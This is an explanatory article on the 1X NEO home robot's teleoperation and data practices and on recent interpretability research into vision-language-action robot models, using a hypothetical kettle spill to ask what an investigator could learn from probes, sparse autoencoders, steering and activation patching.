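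Accounts differ on how much choice the first buyers have. Ynetnews' *NEO* reported that they must agree to let employees see into their homes and control the robot. SMARTmania says sharing data is optional. Both may be roughly right, since an owner who refused every session would have a robot that could do only simple chores.

### How one family's session reaches another family's robot

A remote session produces a long list of pairs: what the robot sensed at each moment, and what the operator commanded. Engineers can train a policy to reproduce those commands. In the simplest method, called behaviour cloning, they adjust the policy's weights $\theta$ to reduce the total error

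$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i, \ell_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

where $o_i$ is what the robot sensed, $\ell_i$ is the instruction and $a_i$ is the operator's command. Larger models use more complicated versions of this, but the operator's commands are still the examples to copy. 1X can then send the new weights to other robots in a software update.

According to ChoZan's *NEO Home Robot*, 1X trained Redwood, NEO's main model, on data from offices and employees' homes. The first customers' robots will therefore arrive with behavior learned in places their owners have never seen, and customers' own sessions will add to it.

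Suppose that in March an Expert clears a family's table and pushes an empty kettle aside with the robot's forearm. In October, a NEO in another city pushes a full kettle aside the same way. Its session log shows that no operator was connected and that the policy issued every command. The log is correct, but the policy may have learned the movement from the Expert in March. This example is hypothetical, but it is plausible because Swann and colleagues found memorised demonstrations inside π0.5.

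A list of the sessions used to train each model version would help an investigator identify sessions that might have led to the movement. To show that the March session mattered, 1X would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the movement disappeared. That would be expensive, and removing one session among thousands might make no measurable difference.

Opting out has a similar limit. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, said in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, "it is virtually impossible to completely unwind". If 1X honours an owner's choice to opt out, later recordings stay out of training, but the model's existing weights will still reflect the earlier ones. If 1X also deletes those earlier recordings, the family gains some privacy, but an investigator loses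 the best evidence of where a movement came from.

Recordings can also reach people who never operated the robot. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum photographed testers' homes to collect training data. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures, and some shared images, including one of a woman on a toilet, in closed social media groups. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and iRobot and the labelling company said the sharing broke their contracts. A log of who operated NEO wouldn't include people who only viewed its recordings, so 1X would need a separate record of everyone who opened one.

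### A cleaner or a trainee

1X calls NEO a "personal housekeeper", and the obvious defence of remote sessions is that many people already let a cleaner into their homes. An Expert connects only when invited and can't keep a front door key. With a proper log, the family would also know far more about what the Expert did than about what a cleaner did. Crowe recounts that Kyle Vogt, who is building a home robot at another company, has noted that people accepted Airbnb and Uber despite early privacy worries.

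The comparison with a cleaner is fair for a single visit, but not for the recordings. A cleaner doesn't normally film the kitchen, and her employer doesn't use the footage to train thousands of other cleaners. Guests can also see a cleaner and talk to her. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, and 48 were happy with it. The respondents chose to take part, so the poll is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

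1X also defends remote help as temporary, arguing that every session teaches NEO to need less of it. Børnich calls this bargain a "social contract", saying, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." KnowTechie reports that Joanna Stern, who tested NEO for the Journal, described the next few years as raising a robot rather than owning a useful one. Crowe doubts that NEO will manage without remote help soon. In November 2025 he wrote that he had yet to see a humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish, and he advised 1X to sell NEO as a body for remote workers.

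The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) is more specific about AIR, its humanoid for factories. An operator controls AIR at the start of every job, the company records every run, and the robot typically learns to do the task itself within a month. The operator stays available for situations the robot hasn't seen before. Homes are much less repetitive than factories, so that timetable probably wouldn't apply to NEO. 1X could still publish the share of chore time that Experts spend in control each month, so that outsiders could see whether it falls.

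## Finding and changing features inside robot models

If a robot's log shows that no remote operator was connected, an investigator has to look at the policy's activations to find out why the arm moved. The part of π0.5 that processes images and language has 18 layers, and each layer produces 2,048 unlabelled numbers for every piece of input. Since 2025, university researchers have been searching these numbers for *features*, patterns that correspond to something a person can name, such as "gripper closing" or "move slowly". They test a suspected feature by *steering*, which means altering the model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour without retraining it.

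### Translating directions into words

Häon and colleagues adapted a method from research on language models and presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2025. A VLA usually starts as a model trained on pictures and text, with a vocabulary of *tokens* (words and fragments of words). In each layer of the network, a component called the feedforward layer adds up a large set of fixed vectors, or lists of numbers:

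$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The vectors $w_i$ are the same whatever the robot sees. The activation $f_i(x)$ depends on the input $x$ and sets how much of each vector goes into the sum. The method has four steps:

1. Score a vector $w_i$ against every token in the vocabulary, using the same table of numbers that the model uses to choose its output tokens.
2. List the tokens with the highest scores. For one vector in π0-FAST, another Physical Intelligence model, they include "slow", "slowest" and "calm".
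3. Collect several vectors with similar lists.
4. While the model runs, set the activations of those vectors to a fixed value and measure how the movement changes.

The first three steps need no robot data, which is scarce and expensive. In these steps, the team sampled ten vectors from each layer and found that recognisable word patterns were about as common after robot training as before it. This was surprising because a VLA outputs only actions, so robot training might have wiped out the meanings of words.

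For the fourth step, the team first tested OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters, on ten tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop chores. They ran ten *rollouts*, or complete attempts, per task for each setting. Amplifying "fast" vectors made the robot's hand move 27.73% further on average than amplifying "slow" vectors, and up to 148.54% further in some settings. All ten comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations. Steering worked very well in some cases, but in at least one it had almost no effect or a slightly opposite one.

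The physical tests used π0-FAST on a UR5, a single industrial arm. The team trained the model on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket at three heights, and 120 recordings of the arm carrying a toy seal to a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. Amplifying six "low" vectors produced the lowest paths across ten rollouts, and amplifying six "slow" vectors produced the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" vectors made little difference. Adding words like "low" or "slow" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

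In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands. At each moment, the team also computed what the steered model would have commanded and compared the two. The test shows that steering changed the commands, but not that a slowed robot would still have delivered the seal.

The group labels are also imprecise. To build the "slow" group, Häon and colleagues searched for vectors linked to "slow" or "safe", and the word lists for three of the six they chose are full of words like "safe" and "safety" instead of "slow". One of the "low" vectors has "high" as the second word on its list. The researchers acknowledge that a group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone near the robot.

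A later test by another group found no reliable effect. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) told an arm controlled by the π0.5 model to "approach the chips" and amplified vectors linked to "red" or "yellow". Over ten rollouts per condition, the arm didn't consistently go to the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those from random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

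### Probing for a known quantity

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a given fact off a model's activations. The researcher chooses the fact in advance and needs examples with the right answer attached. For a quantity $\xi$, such as the height of the hand, the probe is

$$\hat{\xi} = W^\top x + b$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. Take an invented model with only two activations, $x = (0.2, 0.25)$, and a probe with $W = (0.3, 0.4)$ and $b = 0$. The estimated height is 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 metres.

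Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained such probes on four models, including OpenVLA and π0.5, and tested them on a held-out tenth of the data. The probes scored between 0.81 and 1.00 for the position of the robot's hand, where 1 is perfect, and between 0.53 and 0.99 for its orientation. Scores for the movement the model was about to command were well below those for position, and were about a third lower on real recordings than in simulation. An accident investigator would probably care more about the commands, since cameras and joint sensors already record where the hand was.

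The position scores are partly unsurprising, because some VLAs receive the arm's joint readings as input and only have to pass them along. OpenVLA received only one image, so its activations must encode a position computed from that image. Researchers don't yet have a settled theory of why a network would store such quantities in a form that a linear probe can recover. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) approaches this question with the mathematics of control systems.

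A good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. To test that, Buurmeijer and colleagues steered with the probe itself. Suppose the hand should stay below 0.10 metres. The smallest change to the activations that brings the estimate down from 0.16 to 0.10 is

$$u = (0.10 - 0.16)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2} = -0.06 \times \frac{(0.3,\ 0.4)}{0.25} = (-0.072,\ -0.096)$$

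The new activations are (0.128, 0.154), and the probe's estimate is exactly 0.10. The change guarantees only that estimate. Whether the arm stays low depends on the rest of the network, so the team had to test this by running the robot.

The team compared its method with the unmodified π0.5, reworded instructions, and Häon and colleagues' word-based vectors. The figures are the percentage of rollouts with the preferred outcome. The wine bottle test used 100 simulated rollouts per method, and the others used 50 on a real arm.

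| Preferred outcome | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Word-based vectors | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

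These results are impressive for a method that adds about 1% to computing time, and they are the best evidence that a probe can find something that affects a real robot's choice of object. But fifty successes out of fifty are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%, and the team trained its probes on rollouts of the same tasks. It also stopped each evaluation once the robot had handled the object, so we don't know how often the robot would have gotten a banana into the blender. Success rates for the word-based vectors ranged from 3% to 94%, and the lowest was much worse than the unmodified model's.

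In a simulated test of how high the robot lifted an object, steering again did much better than rewording the instruction. Clipping the commands, which means overriding any that would move the hand past the limit, also did much better than rewording, and it requires no knowledge of the network. Clipping is therefore the better choice for a height limit. Steering is more useful for rules like "no metal in the blender", which depend on what an object is and so can't be written as limits on movement.

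### Finding features without choosing them first

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary, and it needs no labels. Researchers use SAEs because a network often spreads one concept over many activations, and each activation takes part in many concepts. In the original version, training minimises

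$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|, \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how active that feature is. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes active features, which pushes most $z_i$ to zero.

Suppose $h = (3, 4)$, the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could reproduce $h$ exactly by using the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, with a penalty of 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. It could also reproduce $h$ exactly by using only the third feature at strength 5, with a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Training favours using the third feature alone because the penalty is lower. If that feature is active whenever the gripper closes on a cup, a researcher might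 label it "grasping a cup".

The penalty also distorts the strengths a little. A strength of 4.95 gives a total loss of about 0.498, slightly lower than the perfect answer's loss. Newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a set number of the most active features. Jin and colleagues kept 64 on average for each list of activations.

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers of OpenVLA and two versions of π0.5, one adapted to LIBERO and the other to DROID, a large collection of recordings of real robot arms in varied places. They checked when each of 120 randomly chosen features was active. For 95 of them (79%), they could name an event or scene that matched the feature's activity.

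Their finding that most features are memorised demonstrations rests on a classifier. The team labelled 30 examples for each dataset by hand, half general and half memorised, and left out ambiguous ones. It then trained the classifier on statistics such as the share of recordings in which a feature is active. The classifier labelled 89% of features as memorised in the language-and-vision part of the DROID version of π0.5, 97% in the LIBERO version, and 99.6% in OpenVLA.

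Those percentages are probably too high. One feature was active when the robot grasped a metal, glass or plastic lid, and it appeared in 116 of the 135 recordings whose instructions mention a lid. The classifier labelled this feature memorised, partly because few recordings involve lids, although a person would call it general. The differences between models are easier to trust than the absolute figures, and they suggest that more varied training data produces more general features.

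Swann and colleagues also steered two of the general features in simulation, on three tasks each. One was active when the hand was lined up above an object, just before a grasp. Amplifying it made the robot hover over the object without picking it up. The other was active while the robot carried something. When they amplified it, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, once pushing a basket out of the way. Both results fit the features' labels, but they also found that many features with clear patterns had little or unpredictable effect when steered.

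### Starting from the movement

Swann and colleagues started with a feature and then looked for events that matched it. Jin and colleagues worked in the opposite order, so that the list of events wouldn't depend on the features:

1. Record 50 rollouts of each task and reduce the path of the hand to a few key moments, typically between four and seven, such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path.
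2. Group similar moments by camera image, hand and gripper position, and progress through the task. Keep the groups that occur in at least half the rollouts.
3. Score every feature by how sharply its activity rises, falls or spikes at those moments.
4. Set the highest-scoring features to zero, one at a time, and run the tasks again.

This worked well on OpenVLA. The unmodified model completed 68.0% of rollouts. Zeroing one of the top five event-related features reduced that to 48.8% on average, while zeroing a random feature had no noticeable effect (68.7%). Features that were very active throughout the task mattered much less than those that changed when the events occurred.

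π0.5 behaved quite differently. In its language-and-vision part, removing any single feature hardly mattered. In the action expert, which generates the movements, removing almost any high-scoring feature reduced success from about 96% to nearly zero, whichever scoring method the team used. This proves that the features are necessary, but cutting the power to the motors would also reduce success to zero. When the team removed features that it had chosen for one task, a different task suffered almost as much, so they probably support movement in general.

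Smaller changes were more informative. Multiplying a feature's activity by 1.5 made the simulated robot lift a bowl about 6 cm higher in one task, and another feature added about 7 cm in a second task, with success in all 50 trials. The first feature came from the random comparison group, so the scoring method had passed over a feature with one of the two clearest effects. This suggests that the method misses a lot.

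On a real arm, altering selected features changed how close the hand came to the chips named in the instruction, but the team couldn't use this to choose the colour reliably. The team also limited the strength of the edits because stronger ones could make the arm move violently and endanger people nearby.

### Why tools for text models can mislead

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that interpretability tools for language models depend on properties that those models happen to have. It lists seven and warns that a VLA may lack two to six of them, depending on its design. When properties are missing, the tools still produce believable numbers, but the numbers no longer mean the same thing. The experiments on π0.5 and OpenVLA provide good examples for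 three of the seven.

A language model has a table that converts internal vectors into words, so scoring a vector against that table indicates which words it makes more likely. OpenVLA and π0-FAST also use such a table, because they output actions as special tokens in the vocabulary. π0.5's action expert outputs continuous movements and has no such table. A researcher could score the expert's vectors against the language part's table, but the top words might have nothing to do with the movement, because some words score highest for any vector.

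A language model has one *residual stream*, a running list of numbers that each layer adds to and from which the model computes its output. π0.5 has one stream in its language-and-vision part and another in the action expert, which uses intermediate results from the first. Jin and colleagues point out that the model discards the output of the language-and-vision part's last layer, so nothing there can reach the motors. Swann and colleagues trained an SAE on that layer and included its features in their count of memorised ones, but steering there did not change the arm's movement at all. An investigator could find a clear "kettle" feature in that layer even though it could not have caused a spill.

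The third property is an output that researchers can check immediately. If they replace a language model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, they can see whether the next word changes. A robot, however, succeeds or fails only after many actions. In one middle layer of OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues' SAE captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as excellent. But when they ran the robot on the reconstructed activations, it completed none of its tasks.

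OpenVLA divides the range of each of seven action values into 256 steps, so a small error can change the step, and the errors add up. In a typical failure, the arm almost stopped, the camera image then stopped changing, and the model kept giving nearly the same command. π0.5, which has continuous outputs, still succeeded at least 95% of the time in the same test. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports the same contrast, with 0% success for a model with 256-step outputs and 99.2% for one with continuous outputs. Two research groups therefore agree that a good reconstruction score is little evidence that an SAE works for a robot unless someone has also tested it by running the robot.

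### What an auditor could do now

All of these experiments used models with public weights. A company that sells a home robot competes on its model, so it has good reason to keep the weights private. To get them, an outside auditor would need the company's cooperation, a legal order, or a copy from the robot's storage. Computing power would then be a minor obstacle, since Jin and colleagues trained each SAE in a few hours on one type of data-centre chip. Collecting recordings from the right kind of robot, labelling them and running new trials would take much longer.

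Suppose the maker of the robot that tipped the kettle hands over the weights and the recorded inputs. Storing all the activations would take too much space, so an investigator would recompute them for the seconds before the spill. She could train a probe on other recordings to distinguish "about to grasp the kettle" from "about to grasp a cup". If the probe indicated the kettle, that would count against the theory that the forearm hit the kettle by accident as the robot reached for a cup. She could then steer the activations towards "cup" and check whether the computed movement turned away from the kettle. If it did, the probe would have found something that influences the movement.

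Of the experiments in these studies, the banana-and-fork experiment comes closest to such an investigation, but it involved only one choice between two known objects. An investigation in a kitchen would be harder. Buurmeijer and colleagues averaged the activations over all parts of the input, as Swann and colleagues did in their main experiments. Because π0.5 divides each camera image into 256 patches, a kettle that fills a dozen of them might barely affect that average. The probe would also need examples of both kinds of grasp from the same model version. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a vector can shift between models and tasks, so a probe trained before a software update might be inaccurate after it.

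An auditor should also ask what supports a feature's label. The support could be:

- a list of related words
- a person's judgement after watching some recordings
- a probe's score on new data
- a change in the robot's movement when somebody altered the feature, compared with altering random ones

Only the last is evidence of a cause, and it applies to the scenes where somebody tried it. Using an AI model to label features doesn't remove the problem. Jin and colleagues used one to describe their groups of events, such as "releasing", but they say the meaning of the individual features remains unclear.

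A more realistic use in the short term is deciding which recordings deserve a closer look. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla tested whether signals inside π0.5 could predict failures on LIBERO. The best signal was a probe's confidence about the direction of the next movement. If this also works on home robots, a maker or regulator with a thousand hours of logs could start by reviewing the moments when confidence was low. Swann and colleagues suggest a similar tool for robots in use, a monitor that warns people when the policy is relying on a memorised sequence. Both tools could be useful even if they don't explain the failure.

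Nobody has shown that these methods work on a robot that moves around a home. LIBERO's 40 standard tasks share only about 20 simulated scenes. Jin and colleagues tested a real arm on a tabletop area of about 34 by 76 cm, and Häon and colleagues tested only picking things up and putting them down with one arm. Research is moving quickly, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), from this month, already traces how changes in wording affect the action-generating parts of π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7. For now, a home robot's owner would learn more from a complete log than from any of these tools, but a maker with the weights, recordings and spare robots could start using the tools today.

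## Testing whether a robot follows the instruction it was given

When a robot tips a kettle, its log may record the instruction "clear the table", but that instruction may have had no effect on the movement. Researchers can test this by changing the instruction but not the scene and checking whether the movement changes. They can also copy part of the model's computation from one attempt into another and see which attempt the arm's movement matches.

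In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang did both with six models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Five are VLAs. The sixth, ACT, takes no instructions and served as a control. The current version of the paper covers more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all of them simulated, and they have released episode-by-episode data for more than 394,000. They conclude that the scene largely determines what these models do, and that the instruction matters mainly when the scene leaves more than one task open.

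### Taking the instruction away

The easiest test is to leave the instruction empty. The LIBERO benchmark has four suites of ten tasks each. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so the camera images don't show which task the robot should do. *LangForce* (2026) points out that in the other three suites, each scene goes with a single task. It also trained a model without instructions to see how well it could do from images alone. In a related test, *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction to π0.5 with a generic command such as "do something".

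The table gives the percentage of successful rollouts. The figures for normal and empty instructions come from Grant, Zhao and Wang.

| LIBERO suite | π0.5, normal instruction | π0.5, empty instruction | π0.5, "do something" | Model trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| Object | 91.0% | 31.6% | 56.2% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% | 47.8% | 90.2% |
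| Long | 86.4% | 56.6% | 72.8% | 86.0% |

A robot that perfectly performed the same task every time would succeed in 10% of Goal rollouts. Without a real instruction, neither model did noticeably better than 10%, so on this suite π0.5 needs the instruction to choose the task.

The results on the Object suite are harder to interpret. The model that never received instructions succeeded 99.6% of the time, so the pictures alone are enough to do the tasks. Yet π0.5's success rate fell to 31.6% with an empty instruction. The empty instruction probably disrupted the model, because all its training examples included an actual instruction. A fall in success therefore doesn't prove that a model was using what the instruction said.

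Other models gave very different results on the same test. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, succeeded in 96% of Object rollouts, while the much smaller SmolVLA failed all 500. On Goal, the success rates of π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 all fell to 12% or less. On a second benchmark, MetaWorld, SmolVLA's success rate dropped by only 3 percentage points on easy tasks but by 21 on hard ones, which the team considers more visually ambiguous.

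An earlier version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, covering three models and about 25,000 rollouts, made the much stronger claim that the models read language but don't use it. It reported that models with empty instructions succeeded about as often as usual, and that their activations distinguished prompts with 99.3% accuracy while behaviour stayed the same. The current figures for π0.5 contradict the claim about behaviour, so anyone who cites the paper should check which version they have.

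The current version still gives reasons to doubt that π0.5 understands its instructions. When the team told it not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts. A home robot with the same flaw might touch the kettle after its owner told it not to. Swapping the object's name also made no statistically significant difference to where the hand ended up. Since π0.5 clearly needs instructions on the Goal suite, it may respond to a familiar sentence as a whole without linking each word to what it refers to.

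A kitchen table resembles the Goal suite more than the others, because a robot could do many things with the same cups and plates. Language should therefore matter more in homes than the Object results suggest, except in routines that the robot has nearly always seen in one setting, the case Ai and colleagues warn about.

### Copying one task's activations into another

*Activation injection* is a more direct way to find out what causes a movement:

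1. Run task A successfully and record the activations of some layers at every step.
2. Start task B in its own scene.
3. At every step of B, overwrite the activations of those layers with the ones from A.
4. Compare the robot's commands with those from ordinary runs of A and B.

In symbols, with $H_t^{(\ell)}$ for the activations of layer $\ell$ at step $t$:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

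The team did this in the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated rollouts, the robot followed task A although the cameras showed task B's scene. It completed task B in only 2.6%. Random activations of the same size disrupted the robot, but its commands were closer to A's in only 45.5% of 200 rollouts, about what chance would produce.

Mixing the two sets of activations had a graded effect. When the recorded activations made up a quarter of the mixture, 4 of 35 rollouts followed A, and when they made up half, 34 did.

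Results for the other models are weaker than the headline figures suggest. The team reports that X-VLA followed A 99.8% of the time, but this excludes the 60% of steps at which the commands were about equally close to A's and B's. Including them lowers the figure to 39.5%. GR00T N1.5 followed A in 57.0% of cases when the team compared commands, but in 6.7% when it compared the hand's velocity. SmolVLA's figure was 52.1%. Injecting at the point the team chose had no effect on ACT, so that test provides no evidence either way.

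The team then trained π0.5 to control a UR10e, a real industrial arm. In one test, the team instructed the arm to stack blocks but injected activations from a run in which it had put a soft toy in a bowl. The arm reached for the toy in 18 of 26 attempts. In the reverse test, it reached for the blocks in all 26 attempts. Without injection, it never did the wrong task. The team also moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recorded run. With injection, the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts and closed on air or picked up whatever was there.

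Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that the model stores a movement as a path through fixed positions, and that the robot doesn't work out where the object is now. The injection results are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. Very little computation remains between the last two layers and the motors, so overwriting both at every step comes close to playing back recorded commands. On the real arm, the team even reused the random noise from the recorded run. Playing back recorded commands would also send the arm to where the toy used to be. Without injection, the same arm went to the toy's new position.

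Ordinary failures are better evidence that a robot relies on fixed positions. In a version of the LIBERO benchmark that moves the objects, π0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one long task, it failed from all 25 starting arrangements in one range but succeeded from 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges.

An investigator who recreates the kitchen table could use this pattern by repeating the test with the kettle a few centimetres to either side. If the robot spills only with the original arrangement, the cause is probably specific to that arrangement rather than a general fault in the model. The team also suggests that a robot that reaches for the wrong place without hesitating probably has a fault in its action expert, while one that never commits to a movement has a fault in its language-and-vision part. Both rules come from faults the team injected, so they may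 not hold for accidents.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

An invented robot shows how a probe can read a fact that has no influence on the movement. The robot moves its hand sideways to position $m$, in centimetres:

$$m = w\,c + (1-w)\,p$$

Here $w$ is 1 if the instruction names a cup and 0 if it names a plate. The number $c$ is the position of the object that looks most like a cup, and $p$ is the position of the object that looks most like a plate.

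Suppose the table holds only a cup, 30 cm to the right. The cup is also the most plate-like object there, so $c$ and $p$ are both 30. The hand goes to 30 whether the owner asks for the cup or a plate. A probe could read $w$ from the activations with perfect accuracy, even though $w$ makes no difference to the movement.

When a plate is added 10 cm to the left, $p$ becomes −10. The hand now goes to 30 if the owner asks for the cup and to −10 if the owner asks for the plate. The formula and the probe's accuracy are unchanged, but $w$ now determines where the hand goes. A researcher has to change $w$ and watch the hand to tell the two situations apart.

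The current version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that a probe on π0.5 identified the type of prompt with 99.3% accuracy, but this doesn't show whether the prompt affected the robot's movement. The team therefore replaced the instructions in the Goal suite with meaningless filler words, and π0.5 completed the intended task in only 12 of 150 rollouts. They then kept the filler words but added a single direction, computed from runs with the true instruction, to the activations in an early layer of the language-and-vision part. π0.5 now completed the task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 139 when given the true instruction. It completed only 6 when the team added a random direction of the same size, and 2 when they added a direction from a different task. This is strong evidence that π0.5 uses the instruction to choose between tasks.

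In a pilot, the team had tried the same kind of edit in two later layers, where it didn't work. If the researchers had stopped there, they could easily have concluded that π0.5 doesn't use this information. A failed edit therefore shows only that that particular edit had no effect at that layer.

The same distinction matters for one of the paper's arguments. The team recorded activations from π0.5's language-and-vision part during runs with the correct instruction and injected them into runs with an empty instruction. Success on Goal rose from 6% to 80%. The team treats this as evidence that vision dominates, but that part of the network also processes words, so the recorded activations would have carried the instruction along with the picture.

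### Which words change the movement

*Activation patching* is the small-scale method that injection extends. It usually replaces activations in one layer during a single computation, rather than throughout a whole rollout. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, from October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi used it on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's Long suite and corrupted the instructions in five ways: synonyms, more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions ("right" for "left"), objects that weren't in the scene, and an empty instruction. For each layer $\ell$ they tested, they calculated

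$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M(\text{corrupted run, with layer } \ell \text{ restored}) - M(\text{corrupted run})$$

where $M$ is the model's error in predicting the demonstrated movement. If restoring one layer's original activations makes the error much smaller, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

Empty instructions and especially reversed directions strongly affected both models, while synonyms and absent objects made comparatively little difference. Much of this analysis relies on *attribution patching*, a faster method that estimates the effect from gradients. When Wulff and Cangelosi checked it against full patching, the results matched closely for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods even gave opposite signs for the change in error. Full patching is more trustworthy,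 and it also showed a large effect for reversed directions.

The two studies agree that the object's name has surprisingly little influence on π0.5. They seem to disagree about empty instructions, because Wulff and Cangelosi cite the earlier finding that models behave almost normally without instructions. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a model can be sensitive to words internally and still complete the task from vision. The discrepancy is smaller in the current figures, where an empty instruction lowers π0.5's success on the Long suite from 86.4% to 56.6%.

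Neither study establishes that π0.5 understands directions. Grant, Zhao and Wang didn't test reversed directions. Wulff and Cangelosi never ran the robot, and they compared every prediction with the original demonstration. They showed that changing "left" to "right" alters the predicted movement, but not that the arm would move to the right.

Other researchers describe the imbalance between words and pictures differently. According to Grant, Zhao and Wang, *VLA-Trace* (2026) found that π0.5 and OpenVLA take in the scene but struggle with the details of instructions. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) argues that shortcuts based on the instruction override what a model sees. Both could be right, because a model that links a familiar sentence to a familiar movement would neglect the details of the sentence and the exact position of the object.

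### Which parts of the picture change the movement

Researchers can also test whether something in the camera frame, such as the kettle, affected the arm. In *Embodied Interpretability* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues do this by blurring parts of the picture and checking whether the model's command changes. This is an example of *interventional attribution*, finding out what an input contributes by altering it.

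Their Interventional Significance Score gives each patch of the image a number. The model first computes its normal command $a^*$. The method then blurs a random selection of patches, computes the new command $\hat{a}_k$, and repeats this $N$ times:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-q)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-m_{k,i})\,\lVert \hat{a}_k - a^* \rVert^2$$

Here $m_{k,i}$ is 1 if patch $i$ stayed sharp in trial $k$ and 0 if it was blurry, and $q$ is the probability of staying sharp. The score is roughly the average change in the command when patch $i$ is blurry. The team used 100 trials for each moment.

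The second measure, the Nuisance Mass Ratio, is the share of the most influential patches that show something irrelevant to the task, such as a wall, a reflection or an unrelated object. If 8 of the 20 most influential patches show the wall, the ratio is 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the ratio for π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, 23 of which were not in its training data. Tasks with higher ratios had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.77. The ratio could help a maker identify tasks that need more testing before release. But the team tried five cut-offs for the top group and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. The correlation also doesn't prove that attention to the background caused the failures, because an unfamiliar task could both raise the ratio and make the robot fail.

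This method seems well suited to investigating the kettle accident. An investigator with the model and the recorded frames could blur the kettle, keep the random noise the same, and see whether the arm's path changes. The analysis takes 5.18 seconds for each moment, compared with 0.079 seconds for a normal command. That is far too slow to run while the robot is moving, but fast enough for an investigation a week later.

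If the subtask is "pick up the cup", a nearby kettle counts as an unrelated object under the Nuisance Mass Ratio, so a policy that ignores the kettle would get a better ratio. But a safe robot has to notice the kettle to avoid it. Anyone using the ratio as a safety test would first have to count everything the arm could hit as relevant.

### Could a robot warn that it is about to fail?

A model's activations may show that an attempt is going wrong before anyone can see it. Yang and Mokalla found that the best predictor of failure in π0.5 was the probe's confidence about the next movement. The model's attention to different parts of the image also helped to predict failure, while signals about the gripper were weaker. Their abstract gives no accuracy or false-alarm rate. Each signal also summarises a whole attempt, but a warning has to come while there is still time to stop the robot.

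Grant, Zhao and Wang's probes predicted with 96.4% accuracy whether GR00T N1.5 would succeed. But the model succeeded in about 84% of its ordinary rollouts, so predicting success every time might be about 84% accurate. The probes could also identify the task with 100% accuracy, so they may have predicted success partly by detecting which tasks were harder.

Explaining an expected failure is more difficult. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a system that raises an alarm and names the likely type of failure. In simulation, it named the right type at the first alarm 41% of the time on tasks it had seen and 27% on new ones. The right type was among its top three predictions 76% of the time on seen tasks and 66% on new ones. On a real robot doing new tasks, its top prediction was right 61.5% of the time, but the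 spread was 44 percentage points, so that figure is very unreliable.

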